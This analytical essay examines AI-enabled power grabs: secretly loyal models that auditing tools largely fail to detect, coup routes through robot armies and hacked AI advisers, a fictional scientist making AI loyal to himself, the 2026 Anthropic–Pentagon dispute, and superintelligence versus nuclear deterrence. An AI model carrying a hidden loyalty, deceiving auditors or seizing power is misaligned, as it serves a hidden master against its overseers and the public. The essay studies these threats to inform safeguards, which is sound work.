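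Petri, an automated auditing program, was similarly poor at telling the loyal models from untouched ones. When given full details of the loyalty, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits of the smallest model before any special training, so these answers were poor evidence of a hidden loyalty.

Auditors do better when they can see more than the model's answers. Lamerton and Roger had another AI read samples of the training data, and it picked out suspicious examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though it raised more false alarms than when they were more common. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, teams with access to the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model failed. Methods that examine a model's internal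 activity have also uncovered hidden objectives. An inspector with full access to the data and the model therefore has a real chance of finding a planted loyalty. But an executive who had planted one could refuse that access by citing security or trade secrets, and the refusal would not look suspicious because companies already guard their data and models closely.

A model that encourages extremists in certain conversations is still far from one that can plan a coup. Davidson and colleagues are worried about AI that can pursue its master's interests in any situation. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone can build such a model with current methods. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one leading model in public use systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering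 some politically sensitive questions. This may have been an accident of training, but it could bias the answers towards that person's views much as a planted loyalty would.

*Secretly Loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, argues that planting a secret loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, would have gained its maker nothing, because the model was not capable enough to act on it effectively. A plotter would wait for AI that could stage a coup, persuade people better than any human can, or make future AI loyal too. AI now does much more of the work of building its successors than it did in 2025, so AI that can pass on its loyalty may be much closer.

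### Routes to power

The most direct route is to command an army in which robots have replaced soldiers. If the robots' chain of command ends with one person, that person can order them to seize power. If the robots are secretly loyal to someone outside the government, that person can give the order, perhaps years after the army bought them. A plotter with much better hacking AI than anyone else could break into robots that were loyal to the state, disable some and use the rest. That would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the robots, since they might share the same security flaws.

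Somebody could also build a new force in secret. In the report's example, a company has automated its own work and owns many factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots make a swarm of small drones to attack key officials. This is the hardest of these routes to believe, because the factories would have to switch to making weapons without any supplier, inspector or intelligence agency noticing. Davidson and colleagues call a deliberate secret build-up by a chief executive riskier and less plausible than growing large first.

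A conventional coup would still need human soldiers, but AI could help mislead them. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. A handful of senior officers use the best hacking AI to break into the adviser and make it tell everyone at once that the army supports the coup. They then occupy the main government buildings without resistance.

This fits Singh's theory well, except that advice each officer receives alone doesn't create common knowledge, where everyone knows what everyone else has heard. Singh told On the Media that a coup depends on common knowledge, and that Twitter spreads information privately. The advice would work better if officers knew that their colleagues all relied on the same system, and it could fail quickly if one respected general denied it on television.

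An elected leader can carry out most of a takeover without soldiers. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but its leaders filled the courts and other institutions with loyalists, and by 2020 observers widely considered it authoritarian. AI could help such a leader plan election campaigns and find gaps in the constitution. It could also enforce laws that governments rarely enforce because they lack staff, and the leader could direct that enforcement at opponents. Replacing officials with loyal AI would remove the people most likely to refuse an improper order, including those who run elections. There might be nobody left with the power to object by the time the leader openly defied a court or dissolved the legislature.

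Each of these steps could look lawful, or at least arguably so, which makes this route hard to stop. Opponents can still resist in the usual ways, since elections take place, judges rule and officials resign in public. But they have to agree that the leader has crossed a line, and a leader with better political advice than theirs can keep them arguing about it. In the interview, Davidson thought AI would learn to persuade people before it learned to plan political strategy, because there is no quick way to check whether a plan for a whole society works. If he is right, a leader might be able to use AI to win elections well before it could help them outmanoeuvre every court and rival party.

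### One scenario from start to finish

The report's story of Nathan Reeves, a fictional scientist, combines all three developments. In 2030 the US government merges the country's most advanced AI work into one programme, Project Prometheus, and gives Reeves very broad authority over it. Congress could still divide that authority, but the merger has removed the competing companies whose experts might later have checked his work.

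Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He had worked with dozens of teams, any of which could have warned the Pentagon or a newspaper. After the last team leaves, no one but Reeves sees how the project builds its models.

Reeves then starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He does not start out wanting to rule the country. Davidson and colleagues think a takeover would most plausibly happen this way, with somebody who at first wants more modest power and later finds that much more is within reach.

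The new systems pass rigorous security tests because no outside organisation has AI good enough to find the loyalty. The Lamerton and Roger experiment makes this step believable when auditors can only question a model. It would be much less believable if Congress had required from the start that inspectors see the training data, and had kept a separate laboratory able to understand it.

The army then adopts drones, tanks and communication networks built with the project's AI. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals find they cannot override him, and he declares himself head of state.

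The story ends with one building surrounded, and Reeves would still have to take control of the rest of the country. Human soldiers would remain at bases across the United States, and by Singh's account their reaction would depend on what they thought the others would do. Reeves would have a great advantage over the Turkish plotters of 2016, because he would control the networks those soldiers use to communicate. He would also need power stations, hospitals and tax offices to keep running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave power back to civilians after discontent spread, because it could not run the country without their cooperation. Reeves could replace strikers with AI and robots, but only if machines could already do most of the country's physical work. Otherwise, a general strike might still defeat him.

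### Reasons to doubt it

Armies may well be among the slow adopters that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Davidson himself expects a modern force to include hundreds of different AI systems, and thinks it might be too hard to make them all secretly obey one actor. Contractors and officers would also be checking the designs, partly because they already fear Chinese sabotage. This is a serious obstacle for a company's leader but a smaller one for a president, who can ask for obedience openly and does not need robots to fill courts with allies. Slow adoption also delays the danger more than it removes it. An army that takes twenty years to automate might have enough loyal machines for a coup after ten, and fear of a rival could speed this up.

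Competition between suppliers is a better protection against a coup by a company. Governments have long guarded against coups by keeping several security forces that can check one another. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on many countries and sixteen case studies to show that this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. Davidson accepts that if a rival company's AI ran half the army, a plotter's chances would be much less clear. But suppliers that appear independent might all use the same leading model to design their systems, and a president could command every supplier's machines at once. De Bruin's finding also depends on soldiers having their own interests to protect, and a machine that waits for orders won't resist unless someone orders it to.

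An aligned AI might refuse an unlawful order, but only if the people controlling it want it to. If its makers trained it to put the law first, it could be a stronger barrier to a coup than a human army, because every copy would refuse. But an argument that persuaded one copy to obey would also persuade the rest. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader could use other AI systems to search for such an argument, or could give the AI false information about what was happening. Soldiers can be fooled in the same way, but they can also check what they are told by talking to their families and reading the news. The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose therefore include a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup, even if that AI is trained to obey the law.

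Finally, fear that their own AI might turn on them could still deter plotters. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Davidson that the head of an AI company, already living comfortably, might not accept even a 5% chance of being deceived by a model that could deceive auditors. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests that it never trained the AI to pass. He also expected companies to release powerful models despite some risk that the models would turn on them, and in that case planting a loyalty might not add much risk. But he conceded that a plotter would want to get the AI into the army faster than a cautious company would, and that fear of the AI could prevent this.

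Filan's argument applies only to people who have that fear. A president who wrongly believed that the army's AI was loyal would go ahead with a coup anyway. The coup might well succeed, but the president would then hold power only until the AI took it.

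## Who would be likelier to end up in control, an AI company or a government?

Today a government would probably win a struggle with an AI company, because it can arrest the company's leaders, take over its datacentres or cut off their electricity. A company could win only if the government noticed its growing power too late to stop it, or had come to depend on the company too much to take those steps.

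### How a company could overpower its state

Cotra argues that a company could gain this kind of power by selling protection. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to track fraud that happens too fast for people to check, and police may need drones to stop assassins' drones. Eventually every army would depend on AI for defense against other armies' AI.

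If an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead, no other supplier's AI would be good enough to defend against the leader's. Police and armed forces would have to buy from the leader, even to protect themselves from its AI. In Cotra's example, "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude" for protection from Claude. If the company had secretly trained its AI to put the chief executive's orders first, the government would be relying on AI agents loyal to the company throughout its police and army.

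The company could also keep its best AI to itself. Cotra thinks it is plausible that a company with sole use of a vast workforce of superintelligent AIs could quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

A government becoming dependent on a company's AI seems more plausible than a company secretly building its own weapons. The government would pay for the systems and invite the company in, and the company would only have to hide a loyalty in the training data, which is easier than hiding factories. But a government would become dependent on one company only if it had no other good supplier. So far, several companies sell models of similar quality, so a government can buy from two or three and drop any it stops trusting.

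### What a state can do to a company

A government's mildest option is to stop buying from the company, which costs the company money but leaves it in control of its AI. A government can also compel a company to supply it. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Prosecutors can also charge executives with crimes.

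Taking over the company is the most drastic legal step, and a court may block it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. About eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, since Congress had not granted it. Congress could pass the necessary law if it feared an AI company.

A government can also cut off what the AI runs on. Large datacentres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity, and their chips come from very few suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. If an AI company rents its computers, a government could therefore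 stop it by putting pressure on their owner. This would work less well against Google, which both develops AI and owns datacentres.

Most governments can do little of this, because the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. France could cancel its contract with an American AI company it depended on, but it could not seize the company's headquarters. Even the US government would find these powers harder to use as it came to depend more on a company's AI, since no president would cut the power to a datacentre that ran the country's air defences.

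### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government used some of these powers against Anthropic and threatened to use others. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which the two sides agree on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the Department's use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

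Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Department might label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from every federal agency and everyone who worked with the Department. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These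 threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Several agencies blocked Claude the same day.

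The Department gave its formal reasons in a memo by Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Department's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Michael also wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operations. He later explained that he meant a meeting at which Anthropic said the Department could call to ask for an exception to one of the two bans.

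The veto that Hegseth objected to was therefore only a promise in a contract, which the Department could have broken without Anthropic knowing. A company would have a much stronger veto if it trained the model to refuse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already run into such refusals in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

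### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin found it hard to reconcile that email with Michael's description of Anthropic as hostile. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order permanently blocks the measures but lets the Department stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

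Government lawyers had already retreated from part of Hegseth's ban. They told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under a 2018 law on supply chain security, ruling two to one that the Department could exclude Claude from its systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Thayer (2026)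 had made a similar case for the Department a month earlier in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a military cannot base its plans on a crucial supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

Thayer is right that an army needs to know what its equipment will do. But it faces that uncertainty with every supplier, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's remaining reason for the penalties was its distrust of Anthropic in particular. The California court thought this a poor reason for such broad penalties, while the appeals court was willing to leave that judgment to the president and the secretary.

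On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

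The government had the upper hand over Anthropic in 2026. It could cut the company off within hours, while the company needed six months to get a final ruling against the broader ban. But Hegseth could threaten to drop Claude because he had other suppliers. If one company's AI were far better than everyone else's, as in Cotra's scenario, that threat would be empty, and the government would have to compel the company or seize it. Losing the Pentagon's business also didn't stop Anthropic from building better AI, and in November its newest model led the rankings.

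### Whether the state would notice in time

The government could easily see the dispute because it began with a contract negotiation and much of it took place in the press. Officials would find it much harder to notice a company that was quietly pulling ahead.

Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a small example. It is good at finding security flaws, which is useful for both attack and defence, and Anthropic released it for defensive work instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic first briefed senior officials and later gave government partners access. According to news reports from around 17 April, which Anthropic submitted to the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, seven weeks after Trump had ordered every agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic used its control over the model cautiously, but a private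 company still decided when the country's main electronic spying agency would get one of the best hacking tools in the world, and officials knew about it early because the company told them.

The largest AI companies still decide much of what officials learn. On 29 September, their executives and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that it provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. He also writes that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year without the company noticing. If a company can miss what its own agents are doing, its reports to the government will be incomplete even when they are honest.

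Timing matters as much as visibility. If a company's AI doubled in capability every month, it would become 64 times as capable in the six months that Trump allowed the Pentagon for replacing Claude, and almost four times as capable in the eight weeks that Truman held the steel mills. A government can cut off electricity in minutes, but it first has to decide that the danger is real, and it may decide too late if it waits for proof.

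If a government acts early, it may ruin a company that meant no harm. The government may also hold back because it fears a foreign rival would overtake its own industry. A company leader who wanted power would therefore do best to look useful and harmless for as long as possible. Employees might still warn the government, and they are probably its best source of information at present, but a company that automates its research will have fewer of them.

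### Who controls the company

If a company did win, very few people might hold control. Anthropic applied to sell its shares to the public on 26 October, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, an October 2026 article in Fortune, explains the control structure described in the filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep the vote after doing so. They would lose it only if the number of co-founders in the holding company stayed below three for 90 days.

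Public shareholders would have almost no control over Anthropic. Investors afraid of losing government contracts could not make it accept the Pentagon's terms. That protects the company's principles if its founders have good ones, but it also means investors could not stop the founders from misusing a superintelligence. The trustees might stop them through the board they elect, if they found out what the company's internal models were being used for. This is still a better safeguard than a single founder with a majority of the votes, because several people would have to agree to a misuse or fail to notice it.

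### If the government takes over

Nationalising the leading AI company would end the danger that its executives overpower the state, but it would also give whoever runs the state control of both the army and the most capable AI. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering its government. Linch envisages the executive branch controlling which models the companies release and what aims they train into those models, and adds that this would have its own problems of concentrated power.

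80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that a political leader could use AI surveillance and policing to subdue the opposition. Anthropic refused to allow two of the uses such a leader would want most, mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldier's consent. The Department asked for them only where lawful, and its request is not evidence of a plan to seize power. But a later president might interpret the law as allowing more, and a nationalised laboratory would have no separate owner to object.

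The danger of nationalising an AI company depends on who receives its powers. Congress could put a nationalised laboratory under several agencies, require regular reports and let judges review its work. An emergency order that put the laboratory under the president's direct command would include none of these checks, and a government that noticed the danger late would probably use an emergency order. A government that acts slowly may therefore fail to take control from the company, or may take it in a way that leaves no effective checks on the president.

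### One author's estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that its developers have solved alignment. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that they hold and so small a group ends up in control is about 12%.

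Heads of government play a part in more than half of the 23%. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company's leader add up to about 8%. nonplus explains that figure by the difficulty of getting past the company's own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and can stop it. The figure therefore presumably covers leaders who act without a head of government.

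These numbers are nonplus's own judgments, based partly on gut feeling and partly on a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and they come with wide ranges. The ranking deserves more trust than the percentages. The events of 2026 support the ranking to some extent, because the government quickly got its way over Claude's place in its own systems. But the company it faced was arguing about a contract, not trying to take power.

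An alliance between a head of government and an AI company is especially worrying because neither side has to defeat the other. The leader would bring the army and legal authority, and the company would bring the AI. A government that was part of the plan would have no reason to stop the company, even if it knew what the company was doing.

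## Would a superintelligence give one country military dominance?

A country with a superintelligence would probably gain military dominance over countries without nuclear weapons, which are the majority, once factories had built the weapons the AI designed. To dominate one of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, it would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation, which is much harder.

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. Britain relies on submarines for this. The United States also has bombers and missiles in silos, and Russia and China have missile launchers that move between hiding places. An attacker can escape retaliation only by destroying these weapons, cutting them off from their commanders or shooting down the missiles they fire.

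### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a superintelligence could give one country military dominance. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working on weapons day and night. They might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, an army that started with horses and rifles would have tanks after a couple of years, and supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

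Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much such a lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs and better tank sights, and it crushed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of only months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

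Like Kokotajlo's thirty-year rule, this argument relies on a short lead during faster progress being equal to decades at the old pace. A three-month lead would be enough only if weapons both improved and reached the troops about 100 times as fast as normal. The coalition, by contrast, had built its weapons and trained with them long before the war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is weak evidence of how a war against a nuclear-armed country would go.

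Aschenbrenner doesn't think nuclear weapons would save the losing side. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. He also thinks robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also takes seriously the possibility that new weapons could leave rivals unable to retaliate. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that one state could in theory gain such an advantage, but argues that rivals would have strong reasons to attack first.

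### What the weapons need besides intelligence

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed each method in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Submarines are the hardest of these targets to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that new technologies together could make it possible to track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers continuously.

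But somebody would have to build the sensors and put them in the sea, including in waters that a rival patrols. The rival could sabotage them, or confuse them by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about the attacker's chances. He notes that radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and that lasers in space might find one up to 200 metres down in clear weather. But he thinks only underwater drones could follow submarines consistently. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its own radar network until 2028.

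AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because spotting a truck in satellite images is the kind of pattern recognition it already does well. An attacker who already had the satellites and missiles might need little new hardware. The defender can respond with netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster launchers. The attacker would also have to find and hit all the real launchers within minutes or hours, at the same time as the submarines and silos.

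Missile defence would need the most factories. It has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them all in under 30 minutes. By Winter-Levy's figures, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Dummy warheads cost much less than interceptors. An AI could learn to tell them from real ones, but it would need data from the rival's missile tests, and the rival could stage those tests to mislead it.

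Hacking needs almost no factories, so a country with a short lead would probably try it first. Aschenbrenner suggests superhuman hacking alone could shut down older armed forces. Nuclear forces would be difficult to shut down this way. The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Hackers also could not rehearse on the real network, because a rival that noticed them might think a nuclear attack had begun.

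Even a successful hack might not stop retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that drones could attack command posts and the weapons themselves very quickly. But Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones would have to travel deep into a hostile country and keep their batteries charged until the attack. If guards found one, the defender could start searching for the rest.

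### Fearon's reply

In September 2025, Stanford political scientist James Fearon set out the main case against dominance in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND. Until nuclear weapons existed, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do terrible harm to the enemy's people. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities even while its own army is losing, so a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are.

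North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. Winter-Levy adds that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength. In the past, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Now the United States cannot safely remove North Korea's government and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

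Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government facing conquest cares a great deal. An AI that found new ways to hurt the other side's population would make little difference to this, since both sides can already inflict such harm.

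To escape the auction, a country would need either a strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely because even a superintelligent AI has limits. It cannot break the laws of physics. It also cannot foresee the direction of an attack if a general chooses it by tossing a coin in private, because it lacks the detailed information needed to predict how the coin lands. Some events are also too complex to predict far ahead. No AI will be able to predict months ahead whether it will be raining in Beijing on a particular day, and whether a war would turn nuclear depends on even more interactions that nobody can observe.

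A disarming strike also can't be tested in advance. Thousands of sensors, missiles and pieces of software would have to work together the first time. An air traffic system is complicated too, but it runs every day, so its engineers can learn from its failures. An AI could simulate a nuclear strike, but nobody could check the simulation's assumptions against a real strike, so a president would have to risk the country on an untested estimate. This is the strongest part of Fearon's case, because it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is.

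The defender could respond in many ways, several of them cheap. It could build decoys and disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. It could program missiles before launch so there is no later signal to hijack, though Fearon calls this dangerous. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior, Russia could use Lake Baikal and China could use Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. A country facing a perfect missile shield could deliver its bombs by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

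Fearon also objects to arguments in which the AI gains a new power every time someone thinks of a countermeasure. He admits he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or the officers who control its missiles. But he says nuclear deterrence might not even be among the five worst problems in such a world. He adds that it would not make sense to race for such powers, since people could not trust even their own government with them.

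### What a superintelligent computer could not calculate

Fearon draws on two works by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Geist and Alvin Moon, examines limits that come from physics and computational complexity (how much calculation a problem requires). For some problems, the calculation required grows so quickly with the problem's size that no computer could finish it. In an earlier book on AI and nuclear war, Geist argued that combining data from many sensors to find every hidden weapon may be such a problem, even for a quantum computer. The defender can make the problem as hard as they like by adding decoys.

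*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, also from RAND, builds on earlier work there that identified such limits. Its list includes information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. Information theory limits codebreaking, for example. If a submarine and its headquarters share a list of random numbers on paper and use each number only once, an eavesdropper without the list cannot decode their messages, because the signal alone does not contain enough information.

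The argument from complexity is weaker. A problem can be intractable in general and still have good approximate solutions in most real cases, and an attacker has to solve only one case. Winter-Levy says he might not go as far as Geist. A superintelligence that could not prove where every launcher was might still guess correctly, although its owner could not confirm the guess before attacking.

### How reliable a disarming strike would have to be

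Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one. On average, three survive. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

| Reliability per warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

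Missile defence can provide some of this reliability. If the attacker disables 99% of the warheads on the ground and shoots down 90% of the rest, the combined reliability is 99.9%, and the chance of escaping retaliation rises to 74%. A mediocre missile defence could therefore greatly help a country already good at finding its rival's weapons.

In reality the failures would not be independent. Suppose the 300 warheads are on ten submarines, with 30 on each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine. The chance of sinking all ten is about 90%, but if one escapes, 30 warheads survive. Or suppose the attack depends on one hack that has a 99% chance of disabling the whole arsenal and otherwise does nothing. Then there is a 1% chance that all 300 warheads survive. The average number of surviving warheads is three in every case.

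Correlated failures make a perfect strike more likely and an imperfect one much worse. They also make it harder for the attacker to estimate its odds of success, because one mistaken belief about the rival's software or decoys could make every attempt fail at once. A defender can guard against a single decisive hack by using several kinds of weapon with different control systems.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk. If p is the chance of complete success, D is the damage from retaliation and the other costs are small, the prize must be worth at least D × (1 − p) / p. The prize would have to be worth 19 times the damage at a 5% chance of success, but only about 1% of the damage at 99%. The paper then assumes that the winner of a race to AGI dominates everyone else completely, so that no threat of retaliation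 remains. Because that assumption is the point in dispute, the paper's conclusion about the race is not evidence against Fearon.

Whether three surviving warheads are too many is a political question. Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* counts a strike as a success if the attacker avoids "unacceptable damage", which leaders would define differently. A ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI and faced no election might accept losses that an elected president would not.

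### Can the defender keep up?

Pimpale argues that the defender's countermeasures are cheap only at today's prices. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins, but the side building interceptors wins if AI cuts their price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. A country with a large lead might then be able to afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all at once.

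This is the best recent argument against Fearon, but its figures are inconsistent. Cutting the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving, and Pimpale predicts a tenfold one. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold saving would be difficult without cheaper manufacturing. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies' costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, their remaining costs, mostly for production and materials, would have to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale does expect components to get cheaper. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can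 cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but closer to the best case than to a safe forecast.

Fearon could also be wrong if AI gives one side a military advantage faster than the other side can protect its weapons. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on this. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Although the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

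Construction delays would affect both sides, but they should usually help the defender. An attacker needs years to deploy large numbers of satellites and sea drones, and the defender would see much of this happening. The defender can put out nets and dummy trucks within weeks. It also doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's, because it only has to make the attacker doubt that an attack would succeed.

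The defender would have much less time if the breakthrough were only in software. Winter-Levy points out that a country could suddenly become much better at analysing the satellite images and signals it already collects, and its rivals might not know. It might then locate most of a rival's launchers within weeks and use hacking to delay the order to retaliate. That makes takeoff speed more important than any particular weapon. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead would make a disarming strike possible, but too uncertain to justify the risk. That seems right for a cautious government, though a desperate or reckless one might try anyway.

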